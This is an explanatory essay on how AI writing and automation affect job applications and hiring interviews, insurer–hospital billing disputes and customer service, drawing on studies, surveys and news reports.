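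The button most helped workers who had previously written generic letters, so letters became more alike. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average had about a half-percentage-point higher chance of a callback, which on this site means a private conversation with the employer. After the launch, that difference fell by 52%, to about a quarter of a point, and tailoring was no longer linked to job offers.

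Employers couldn't see who had used the button, and they discounted other letters as well. The link between letters and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have come from ChatGPT, but workers who still wrote their own letters presumably got less credit for them. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than those who hadn't.

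As employers turned to past work instead, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%. Cui, Dias and Ye found no measurable change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies examine different changes and measure different outcomes. Galdin and Silbert's simulation removes every written signal, while the real button in Cui, Dias and Ye's study was used for about one letter in six, and the other letters still carried some information. Employers can also fill as many jobs as before with less able people, and the number of jobs filled falls only slightly in the simulation. Cui, Dias and Ye don't measure ability directly. The stable completion rate they find is reassuring, but it counts a mediocre website the same as an excellent one.

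The two studies differ on how well a worker's record can replace a cover letter. Cui, Dias and Ye suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost information, while Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that reputation is a poor guide to ability. Employers could have turned to reputation because it was the best information they had left.

So these employers first responded by changing what they looked at, without buying software to read the letters. But the reputation score they turned to also determines the default order in which Freelancer shows them bids, so an employer who ignores the letters and starts from the top of the list is relying on an existing automated ranking. Freelancer also limits how many bids each member can submit, which may be why applications didn't surge. The launch therefore shows how employers respond when letters become less informative, but it provides little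 evidence about what they do when the number of applications triples.

Outside Freelancer, the effect of AI writing depends on who uses it and for what. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that applicants' access to AI can increase or reduce evaluators' mistakes. In the paper's experiments on hiring and start-up investing, access to ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

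### When to ignore what applicants write

Qian and Yu's case for hiring on credentials and work history gives some support to employers who disregard cover letters. The value of letters falls quickly as applicants differ more in their skill at producing impressive material. In one of their examples, the employer hires half of the applicants, and choosing them by credentials produces matches worth 1.375 per applicant. If *s* measures how widely that skill varies, the best possible use of letters adds only about 0.0098/*s* when *s* is large. At *s* = 10, this gain, after subtracting the burden of letters on applicants, is less than a tenth of one percent of what credentials achieve.

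This result assumes that credentials are reliable and that the employer can't learn about applicants in other ways, such as interviews. It also doesn't address fairness to people with few credentials. *Can Labor Markets Function in the Age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, 2026) considers those people. In Qian and Yu's summary, a firm that can no longer learn much from applications relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have done well. A fairly cheap assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give those people a chance again.

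Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good hire is worth 100, and that an interview costs 20 and reveals whether an applicant is good. If 30% of experienced applicants are good but only 10% of newcomers are, interviewing an experienced applicant gains the employer 10 on average, while interviewing a newcomer loses 10. Employers may once have used strong cover letters to pick out the newcomers worth interviewing. When every letter is strong, the letters no longer help them choose, so they interview no newcomers.

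Suppose the employer adds a short test that costs 2 per applicant. Every good applicant passes, and so does a fifth of the others. Out of 100 newcomers, 28 pass, including all 10 good ones. Testing all 100 costs 200, interviewing the 28 costs 560, and the 10 hires are worth 1,000, so the employer gains 240 and has a reason to consider newcomers again. The test could be a phone call or a work sample that a person marks, but at high volume the cheapest version is likely to be automated.

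### What AI interviews add

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI interviews. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent identified itself as AI at the start. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whether to make an offer after reviewing the interview and a standardized test.

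Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants who spoke to the AI and 8.70% of those who spoke to a person. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to stay for a month, which suggests that the AI did not just make weak candidates look good. The newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive.

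About 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Transcripts suggest that the AI kept more consistently to the required topics, which gave recruiters more information to use in their decisions. But recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, which used up some of the time the firm saved on interviewing. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended.

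These jobs suit a standard set of questions, so the results may not carry over to a search for a hospital director. But the results show that an employer can automate interviews, one of the most time-consuming parts of hiring, and still have a person decide every case.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI interview gives recruiters information that a résumé doesn't. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the interviewing system. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview, but recruiters received the resulting report for only half of the candidates in their pool. The recruiters chose a shortlist, and a hiring manager who didn't know about the reports interviewed everyone on it. Of the candidates chosen with a report, 46% passed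 the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without one.

A second experiment used 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job. The difference was similar, at 20 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Among applicants who completed the AI interview, 21% had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had a skill at all. Credentials on a résumé therefore aren't always reliable either, which weakens the case for using them alone.

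The reports helped most with junior candidates. Given one candidate who passed the final interview and one who failed, a statistical model using résumés and other ordinary information ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time for junior jobs, and 79% of the time when it also used the AI interview. For more senior jobs, the figure rose only from 78% to 86%. This fits the argument that a cheap assessment helps people without much of a record, though Aka and colleagues measured interview results, not performance at work.

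In both experiments, the recruiters without AI reports still had a machine-generated score of how well each résumé matched the job. The experiments therefore tested recruiters with one automated tool against recruiters with two, and don't show how either group would compare with people reading résumés without help.

### Applicants who drop out

AI interviews can also drive applicants away. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured this with more than 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. They asked one group to record answers to questions on a website without an interviewer, and another to attend a live online interview with a person. A third group had no interview at this stage.

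| Study | What applicants had to do | How many were lost |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Talk to an AI voice agent | 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of cases had technical problems |
| Aka and colleagues | Complete a 30- to 40-minute AI interview | About 75% of those invited didn't complete it |
| Avery and colleagues | Record answers with no interviewer present | 53% fewer continued than with no interview |
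| Avery and colleagues | Attend a live online interview with a person | 20% fewer continued than with no interview |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the 5% counts people who had already begun talking to the AI, while the 75% includes people who might not have turned up for a human interviewer either. Avery and colleagues' comparison is the most useful because it shows that any interview puts some people off and that a recorded one puts off many more. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more competition, because an employer can invite anyone to record answers.

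Requiring an interview can appeal to an employer with too many applications partly because some applicants drop out. In Aka and colleagues' first experiment, the requirement cut 4,323 applicants to 1,108 without a recruiter reading anything. It works like an application fee, except that it takes applicants' time instead of their money. At 35 minutes each, those 1,108 people spent about 650 hours in total on four job openings. Aka and colleagues conclude that such interviews shift the burden of screening from firms to applicants.

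It is less clear whether the right people drop out. In the second experiment, 16% of those who hadn't completed the interview reported a new job five months later, compared with 21% of those who completed and failed it. Aka and colleagues infer that the dropouts were looking less hard for work. But Avery and colleagues found that recorded interviews deterred some of the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men. Both can be true, since a well-qualified person with a good job may not be looking hard for another, though an employer would still want to hear from them.

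Applicants don't always object to AI interviewers. When Jabarian and Henkel let people choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% chose the AI, which was available at any time. They had lower average test scores than those who chose a human. An employer could therefore use the choice itself to assess applicants, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* points out, though applicants might choose differently once they knew. A Greenhouse survey of 2,832 job seekers found that they will accept AI interviews if a person reviews the results and the rules are clear, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an organization when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

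The time an interview takes may not protect employers for long, because some applicants already use AI to answer interview questions. If software could complete the whole interview, finishing one would no longer show that an applicant was interested or could do the work.

### How many employers have automated, and why

Estimates of adoption vary with what counts as automation. In a 2025 survey by the consulting company Insight Global, which Burleigh cites, 99% of hiring managers said they used AI somewhere in hiring, including for scheduling. Stanford HAI estimates that 90% of US employers use AI to sort and rank applicants. In Greenhouse's November 2026 poll, the share using structured AI interviews was about half, or 73% including those who planned to within a year.

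Ranking applicants can in effect reject them without anyone deciding to. Shapero says LinkedIn's hiring assistant doesn't automatically reject anybody. But if it ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter stops after 50, the other 950 lose their chance because of how the software ranked them.

Some employers would have automated screening even without AI-written applications. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies three large companies in Mexico that hire warehouse workers, drivers and shop staff, and that wanted fewer recruits to leave within 90 days. Applicants answer 42 multiple-choice questions about their attitudes and habits through a chatbot, and a model trained on each company's earlier recruits predicts who will stay. The system doesn't use application letters, so machine-written letters didn't force these companies to automate. Surveys that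 count such employers as responding to AI-written applications overstate how much automation is a response to applicants.

Other employers are clearly reacting to AI, but not always by automating. In the November poll, 90% believed they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did so. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) gives the figure for the UK and Ireland as 89%. These are employers' beliefs about their own mistakes. An employer that suspects one error a year counts the same as one that suspects them daily, so the poll can't show how many candidates lost out.

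Burleigh reports that nearly two-thirds of job hunters use AI for tasks such as writing résumés and preparing for interviews. Machine-written prose is therefore poor evidence that an applicant is fake. Even a careful recruiter who mistakes one real applicant in twenty for a fake will reject 50 out of every 1,000 real applicants.

Automated screening creates a different problem. Pagan and colleagues found that AI evaluators prefer applications written by certain AI models, regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant could then gain by switching chatbots, and others would have to follow. Employers who automate to avoid judging letters on meaningless differences may end up selecting candidates by which chatbot they used.

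Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, argues that employers can't solve the problem with people alone, because only three in 100 applications reach an interview and more human interviews can't close that gap. This is a good argument if the aim is to interview every applicant, but an employer with one job to fill only needs to find someone suitable. In the November poll, more recruiters had added a human interview than were using AI interviews.

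None of these studies compares similar employers that received the same surge of applications and did or didn't automate, so none can show whether software was necessary, but a rough calculation suggests when it might be. At five minutes each, reading the 34,493 applications for the junior engineering job would take one recruiter about 72 working weeks. Reading 300 at random would take 25 hours. If one applicant in 20 is suitable, the recruiter can expect to find 15 in that sample. If only one in 500 is, about 69 of all the applicants are suitable, but the recruiter is more likely than not to miss every one. An employer looking for someone that rare needs a way to narrow down the applications before anyone starts reading.

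## Medical claims: do the two sides' machines cancel each other out?

A US health insurer has to answer every claim, whereas an employer with too many applications can read a few and ignore the rest. A hospital that ignores a refusal doesn't get paid, so neither the insurer nor the hospital can easily avoid dealing with what the other's software produces. One side's gain is also often the other's loss, because they are dividing money between them.

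### From the visit to the payment

Insurers must approve some treatments before they begin, which is called prior authorization. After a visit, the doctor writes notes, and coders translate them into standard codes for the patient's conditions and treatments. The codes largely determine the price. Insurers usually pay a fixed amount for a given type of hospital stay, and more if the claim lists a complication or a second illness. They also pay more for office visits coded as more complex. The insurer may pay the claim, deny it, or pay for a less complex case than the hospital billed, which is called downcoding. The hospital can then appeal.

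| Step | What hospitals' and doctors' AI does | What insurers' AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Fills in forms and drafts the medical justification | Sorts requests and helps decide them |
| Notes | Turns the conversation with the patient into notes | Nothing |
| Billing codes | Searches notes and lab results for conditions to bill | Nothing |
| Review of the claim | Predicts which claims the insurer will deny | Looks for fraud, errors and codes that seem too high |
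| Appeal | Picks denials worth contesting and drafts letters | Can draft the reasons for a denial |

In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) say there is little solid evidence of how widely either side uses AI or how well it works. The piece summarizes their article "The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review," which draws partly on their assessments of AI tools at Stanford's hospitals.

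The best figures on insurers' use of AI come from state regulators. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by the staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, reports that 84% of 93 insurers said they used AI. Their answers were due in January 2025, and the survey counted some statistical models much older than chatbots as AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that of the 76 insurers selling individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, but only nine were doing so to deny them.

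The low number for denials is less reassuring than it looks, because if software approves the easy requests and passes the rest to a person, that person may already suspect that the rest should be denied. The law requires many insurers to have a medical professional review each denial, but Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary of the file can suggest the answer in advance.

Figures for hospitals vary more. In a 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit health systems, 60% were testing or using software that writes notes, and 45% software that assigns codes on its own. But only 14% of respondents in a 2025 Experian survey were using AI for billing and collecting payment, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026).

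### Who reacted to whom

Hospital and insurance executives describe their automation as a response to the other side's. The finance chief of HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded US hospital chain, called its AI tools a response to growing denials and underpayments by insurers, Roy and S K reported for Reuters in March 2026. Sarah London, who runs the insurer Centene, said her company was adding AI to its payment checks to keep pace with hospitals' use of AI in billing, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*.

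The dispute is older than the current AI tools. Researchers found that hospitals billed for more complex cases between 2012 and 2016, though patients didn't become correspondingly sicker. Each side therefore had reasons to automate before the other did, and the order in which they bought AI wouldn't show who started the dispute.

For individual organizations, it is sometimes clearer that automation was a reaction, at least by their own accounts. Rush University System for Health in Chicago built a bot after one insurer sharply increased its demands for medical records and its denials of care as unnecessary. Those denials have since fallen, and some of the demands have dropped by 25%, according to HFMA. A co-owner of Renew Wellness, a chain of physiotherapy clinics, told Healthcare Brew that without software to automate its authorization requests and appeals, the chain would have to turn patients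 away.

Insurers' staff may be under similar pressure. Fawad Butt, a former chief data officer at UnitedHealthcare, says people with old technology face a "deluge of appeals" from hospital software that contests everything. Butt now runs a company that sells AI agents to both sides, so he benefits if both believe they need the agents.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report early evidence that note-writing software can lead to more intensive billing, and that insurers have responded by downcoding, which means changing a claim to a lower-paying billing code. Doctors and state regulators objected, and several insurers paused or withdrew their downcoding policies. Patients can now use AI too, through companies such as Claimable that write appeal letters for them.

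Spending figures don't show which side is ahead. Menlo Ventures, which invests in healthcare AI, estimates that insurers accounted for only about $50 million of the $1.4 billion spent on it in 2025. But UnitedHealth alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, so Menlo's estimate probably leaves out much of what insurers spend on building their own AI.

### How much AI adds to hospital bills

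The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans, has tried to measure how much hospitals gain from AI coding. Its *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* estimates that about $663 million in inpatient spending "may be tied to AI-powered coding tools." It links at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending only to "more aggressive coding practices." The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...*, attributes both amounts to AI-enabled coding and combines them into $2.3 billion. Under the first publication's more careful wording, only the inpatient amount, less than a third of that total, may be tied to AI.

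Even the smaller figure relies on inference. The association looked at hospitals publicly known to use AI and found others with similar billing patterns, but a hospital could show the same pattern because it had hired more coders.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes the inpatient analysis for the association. In the tenth of hospitals with the largest increases, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. Inpatient costs per member rose 9% between 2023 and 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that rise, or just under two percentage points, to more intensive coding.

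Their main evidence that care didn't change comes from childbirth. At hospitals where diagnoses of anemia from blood loss had grown by more than 30%, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. The share who received a transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, or about one extra transfusion for every 21 extra diagnoses. Some of these hospitals may have been catching up, since other hospitals were already diagnosing 7.9% of maternity patients in 2022. But by 2025 they were well above the other hospitals, which had reached 8.2%.

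Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat this anemia with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't disprove the diagnosis. This is a good objection to the comparison with transfusions, but it doesn't explain why, in one audit, fewer than 20% of the maternity cases at a hospital system met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. However, an insurer ran that audit and picked a hospital system with an unusually large increase.

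The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives other reasons for more complex billing, pointing out that patients are older and sicker and that simpler treatments have moved out of hospitals. These trends probably explain some of the general rise, but they don't easily explain why a tenth of hospitals changed so much faster than the rest.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross association published a new estimate of $942 million over two years. Companies that sell the tools reply that AI corrects years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). They could be right, but bills would still rise, because a hospital that starts billing for a condition it used to treat without recording receives more money for the same care. That may be fairer to the hospital, but the extra money comes from whoever pays the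 premiums.

The transfer can be much larger than the value of the time saved. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites one health system where note-writing software raised revenue by $1,004 per clinician per month, about $12,000 a year. It puts the time saved by such software at only about two hours per physician a year. The revenue figure comes from a report on one vendor's product, so other hospitals may gain less.

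### What the disputes cost

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, citing a 2024 study, reports that each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor or hospital $20 to $30. Its conclusions about AI draw heavily on a private workshop with hospitals, insurers, investors, technology companies and federal agencies. Several participants described "bot wars," in which automation multiplies the messages exchanged about a single request, but the report doesn't measure how common these are.

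Cheaper messages don't save money if there are enough of them. If AI lowers the cost of each round by a share *f* and raises the number of rounds by a share *g*, the total cost becomes (1 − *f*)(1 + *g*) times what it was. It falls only if

*g* < *f*/(1 − *f*).

If each round costs half as much, doubling the number of rounds uses up the whole saving. The institute finds no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost of a claim once spending on the software is included.

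Disputes could multiply because AI makes smaller sums worth fighting over. Premier, a company that works for hospitals, estimated that contesting a denied claim cost $57.23 in 2023 and that 70% of appeals succeeded. At that cost and success rate, an appeal is worthwhile only if the claim exceeds about $82. If AI halved the cost, the threshold would fall to about $41. Lower costs also make smaller claims worth reviewing for insurers. Sheila Augustine, who directs patient finances at Nebraska Medicine, told HFMA that insurers used to examine claims of around $100,000 in advance but now look at much smaller ones.

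Premier also estimated that hospitals and doctors spent more than $25 billion fighting denials in 2023, and that nearly $18 billion of this was potentially wasted because the insurer eventually paid. The $18 billion overstates the waste if some appeals succeeded only because the hospital supplied documents it should have sent at the start, but it also leaves out what insurers spent. These figures are too old to show much about AI, but they show how much money is at stake. A 10% change in the $25 billion would be about as large as the Blue Cross association's whole $2.3 billion estimate.

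Denial rates have changed little. Kodiak Solutions, which sells billing services to hospitals, found that insurers initially denied 11.65% of claims in the first 11 months of 2025, up from 11.41% in 2024. This could mean that insurers' better detection and hospitals' better paperwork are canceling each other out, or that neither has had much effect yet. The rate also excludes claims that insurers pay at a lower price. A finance executive at Kaiser Permanente told HFMA that Kaiser probably sees more of these than outright denials.

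At Cleveland Clinic, insurers first deny more than 15% of claims, but under 2% remain denied after appeals, according to Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*. Insurers therefore end up paying most of the claims they first deny. They do keep the money for longer, which may be part of why they deny the claims.

### Whether patients get better or worse care

Prior authorization may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, but spending figures alone don't show whether the treatments it prevents are useless or necessary. Preventing useless treatments is a real saving and spares patients the risks, whereas preventing necessary ones saves the insurer money at the patient's expense.

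Appeals overturn only about a tenth of all denials in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Patients and doctors appeal just 12% of denials, and 82% of those are overturned. The 82% rate can't be applied to all denials, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Still, many people with good cases may give up without appealing.

Mello and colleagues think AI could help patients by approving clear requests at once and making sure that doctors send complete information. They also describe how it could entrench bad decisions. Hospitals use software to predict which appeals will succeed, based on each insurer's past behavior. If an insurer consistently rejected valid appeals, the software would predict that similar appeals would fail, and hospitals would file fewer of them. Mello and colleagues recommend that medical professionals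 decide complex requests without an AI summary recommending denial.

### When both sides' gains cancel out

Hospitals could gain nothing from their software and still be unable to give it up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 for one type of hospital stay. Some hospitals buy software that finds a second condition in each patient's records, which raises the price to $12,000. The insurer's software downcodes all of these bills to $10,000, and the hospitals appeal and win half the time. Each side spends $60 on each dispute. The insurer then lowers its rates for all hospitals by one-eleventh, which brings its average payment for these bills from $11,000 back to $10,000.

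| | Average payment to a hospital with the software | Payment to a hospital without it | Both sides' spending per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10,000 | $10,000 | None |
| Some hospitals buy software | $12,000 | $10,000 | None |
| The insurer downcodes and hospitals appeal | $11,000 | $10,000 | $120 |
| The insurer lowers its rates | $10,000 | $9,091 | $120 |

Patients have received the same care, but hospitals with the software are now $60 worse off per patient than at the start, before counting the software's cost. A hospital that gave it up would lose another $849 per patient. Hospitals that never had it have lost $909 per patient because of what other hospitals did, so they now have a strong reason to buy it.

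Real insurers may not recover the whole increase, but the danger to hospitals without AI is plausible. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that broad payment cuts could fall hardest on these hospitals, which tend to be small, rural or independent. Their rivals' automation would then put pressure on them through the insurer they share.

Medicare Advantage suggests that payment rules drive much of the race over coding. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, so they gain from recording more illnesses. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 report by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, to argue that upcoding by insurers contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. Some insurers have therefore coded intensively when the government pays, though insurers object to the practice when they pay for it themselves.

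### Where automation saves work

Automation is most likely to save work when the two sides agree on what the insurer covers and only need to exchange information. If a scan meets the insurer's criteria but the request lacks a document, software can flag this during the visit. Optum, which belongs to UnitedHealth, reports that its system cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68% in a pilot at Cleveland Clinic. Rediger (2026), in *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, argues that AI could reduce waste more widely by checking claims against insurers' rules before hospitals submit them. But those rules vary a lot. At least one of four large insurers requires prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedures, and all four require it for only 3% of these.

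When the two sides disagree about whether a patient needs a treatment, better software gives each side more material for its case. Faster exchanges may bring a decision sooner, but they don't resolve the disagreement.

The evidence so far suggests that automation saves some work on routine requests, moves money toward hospitals through higher bills, and risks adding to the cost of contested claims. Nobody has shown that the savings exceed the added costs. UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and HCA expects about $400 million, but these companies' forecasts don't help much to settle the question. Any part of an insurer's saving that comes from paying hospitals less is a loss to the hospitals, so it shouldn't count as a saving for the system.

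### Data that would decide the question

To settle this, researchers would need to follow the same claims through both the hospital and the insurer. They would need the number of exchanges per claim, the staff and software costs on both sides, and the final payment after appeals. They would also need the date each hospital and insurer switched on each tool, so they could compare early and late adopters without guessing who used AI. Independent clinicians could check a random sample of records to see whether the added diagnoses were right, and whether patients who were denied treatment got worse.

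Insurers in most federal programs must now publish prior authorization figures every year, though KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* finds them incomplete. Medicare is also testing AI-assisted prior authorization for a few services in a program called WISeR. According to *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, the program will track refusals, successful appeals, delays and signs that patients still urgently need care. But traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, so the trial mostly compares AI-assisted review with no review and can't show whether AI does the work more cheaply or accurately than people would.

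## Customer service and interviews: do people return without a rule?

Customers who dislike a company's chatbot can often switch to a competitor, while hospitals and patients can't easily leave an insurer. If companies ever bring people back without a law requiring it, customer service is one of the most likely places. Employers also have a reason to involve people in hiring again, because they suffer when software picks the wrong person.

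### How companies automated customer contact

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched a chatbot with OpenAI in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot soon handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the chatbot did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Conversations took two minutes on average, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

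Companies then began to automate phone calls. The car rental company Hertz now sends half of its calls to an AI voice and has cut its cost per call by more than half, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents* (2026).

Other companies have given AI to their staff. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that an adviser at the cosmetics company who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now types a request. With handling time cut by 64%, the same number of cases takes little more than a third of the hours, so L'Oréal may need fewer advisers even though customers still deal with a person.

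These decisions don't look like reactive automation, because lower costs are enough to explain them. Judging by the returns, rivals don't seem to have forced them either. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 senior business leaders and found that customer service departments had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, the highest share among ten business functions. Only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI projects. A company without a chatbot loses little to rivals whose chatbots don't pay for themselves, though some of these projects may be too new to judge.

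### How customers responded

In February and March 2026, Gartner also surveyed 3,566 customers, including consumers and business buyers. In their most recent dealings with customer service, they were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots hadn't changed measurably since 2022.

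Customers don't seem to object to AI itself. Gartner reports that half said companies' use of generative AI made service easier, but 87% said a company that uses it must also let them reach a person. The option to switch to a person was also the change most likely to persuade those unwilling to use AI for service.

Customers still contact the company when they need to make a transaction, get information about their account or solve a complicated problem. If ChatGPT answers more of the easy questions, the ones that reach the company will be harder on average. That should make the company's staff more useful and its own chatbot less useful.

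Chatbots do worst on such problems. *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, reports that US bank and telecom customers give simple digital tasks average scores of 40 to 50, while scores for complex ones sometimes fall below zero. Bain also thinks customers are less willing to take no for an answer from a machine. Someone who wants a fee canceled may argue with an agent and a supervisor and then give up, but if a bot refuses, most people will insist on speaking to a person, even if the person will also say no.

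Bain expects that customers may eventually accept the bot's answer if human agents never give them a better one. If so, an agent without the authority to cancel the fee is useful to the company only until customers learn that asking for a person is pointless.

Some of the frustration comes from the goals companies set for their chatbots. Small (2026), in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, describes a Qualtrics report in which nearly one in five people who had used AI customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI in general. Small blames companies that measure success by how many customers they keep away from staff, which counts customers who give up as successes along with those whose problems the bot has solved.

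### AI agents that deal with companies for customers

Customers can now use an AI agent to deal with companies for them. Pine, a start-up, sells one that looks up a provider's prices and promotions, phones the provider, gets through its automated menu and bargains for a lower bill. It can also dispute charges and cancel subscriptions, according to Pine's *How AI Agents Handle Bill Negotiation, Disputes, and Cancellations in 2026* (2026). Pine claims more than 53,000 users, a 93% success rate in negotiations and an average of 270 minutes saved. The success rate is weak evidence because Pine is reporting on its own product, especially if it counts any reduction as a success.

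Pine's *When Companies Refuse to Talk to Your AI* (2026) acknowledges that some service representatives hang up when they recognize an AI voice, saying they don't speak to computers. Pine then suggests that customers go to a store and negotiate in person from a script the AI has written. The company's refusal to automate its side therefore puts a person back on the customer's side too. Amazon's site is closed to one shopping agent for a different reason, the temporary court order against Perplexity.

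An AI agent that phones a company like Hertz could easily reach another AI, but cases where two AIs settle a complaint still appear to be rare. Commonwealth Bank of Australia alone handles more than two million customer conversations a month, according to Microsoft, which helped build its system. If every Pine user made one call a month, the total would be less than 3% of that, spread across many companies. Pine's competitors would need to be far larger than Pine for such cases to become common.

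Gartner's finding that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task doesn't contradict this. The tasks could include booking an appointment or submitting documents through the company's own system, with no second AI involved.

Tools for machine-to-machine service are also at an early stage. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* proposes a shared vocabulary for a customer's agent and a company, with messages such as REFUND to request a refund and ACCEPT to agree to one. In November 2026 Klarna introduced a personal assistant that handles returns and bookings, but EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a small group of early users can try it. The assistant works through WhatsApp and iMessage and drafts email replies for the customer to approve, according to Klarna's *Von Rücksendungen bis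 hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (2026).

If many customers used AI agents to call companies, they could put pressure on those companies, because a customer's willingness to wait on hold shows that they are serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internet provider has 1,000 customers and gives $20 a month off to anyone who calls and threatens to leave. Only 50 people put up with the wait, so the discounts cost $1,000 a month. If agents called for 500 customers, the discounts would cost $10,000 a month, and most of the extra callers would have stayed anyway.

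The provider could use a bot to bargain with the agents. It could also refuse AI callers or cut the discount to $2, which would bring the cost back to $1,000. A lower discount needs no new technology, but it would keep fewer of the customers who really meant to leave.

### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was hiring so that customers could always talk to a person. Some reports took this as regret about AI. A spokesperson replied that the program was "a small test designed to complement our AI setup," according to Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*.

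The chatbot had never replaced most of Klarna's human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" who worked for Klarna through contractors. If that means 2,000 to 3,000 people, the chatbot, which did the work of 700, did about a fifth to a quarter of the total work. It could still handle two-thirds of the chats because it took the short, easy ones, and because agents may have had work outside chat.

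Automation then kept growing. Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call, according to Customer Experience Dive, that by the third quarter of 2025 the AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna mainly changed how it finds its human agents. It now recruits some of its customers, who can work when they like, much as Uber drivers do. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that satisfaction scores are "through the roof," but doesn't give the scores. AInauten's *Gig workers are endlessly exploited*, a summary of a Guardian article, describes the agents as outside gig workers who take the harder cases. Customers gain a person to talk to, but that person may have less secure work than the agent who used to do the job.

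Accounts differ on whether anyone lost a job when Klarna introduced its chatbot. Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna laid off workers in 2024. Siemiatkowski says that Klarna simply used fewer outside agents and that their employers moved them to other clients.

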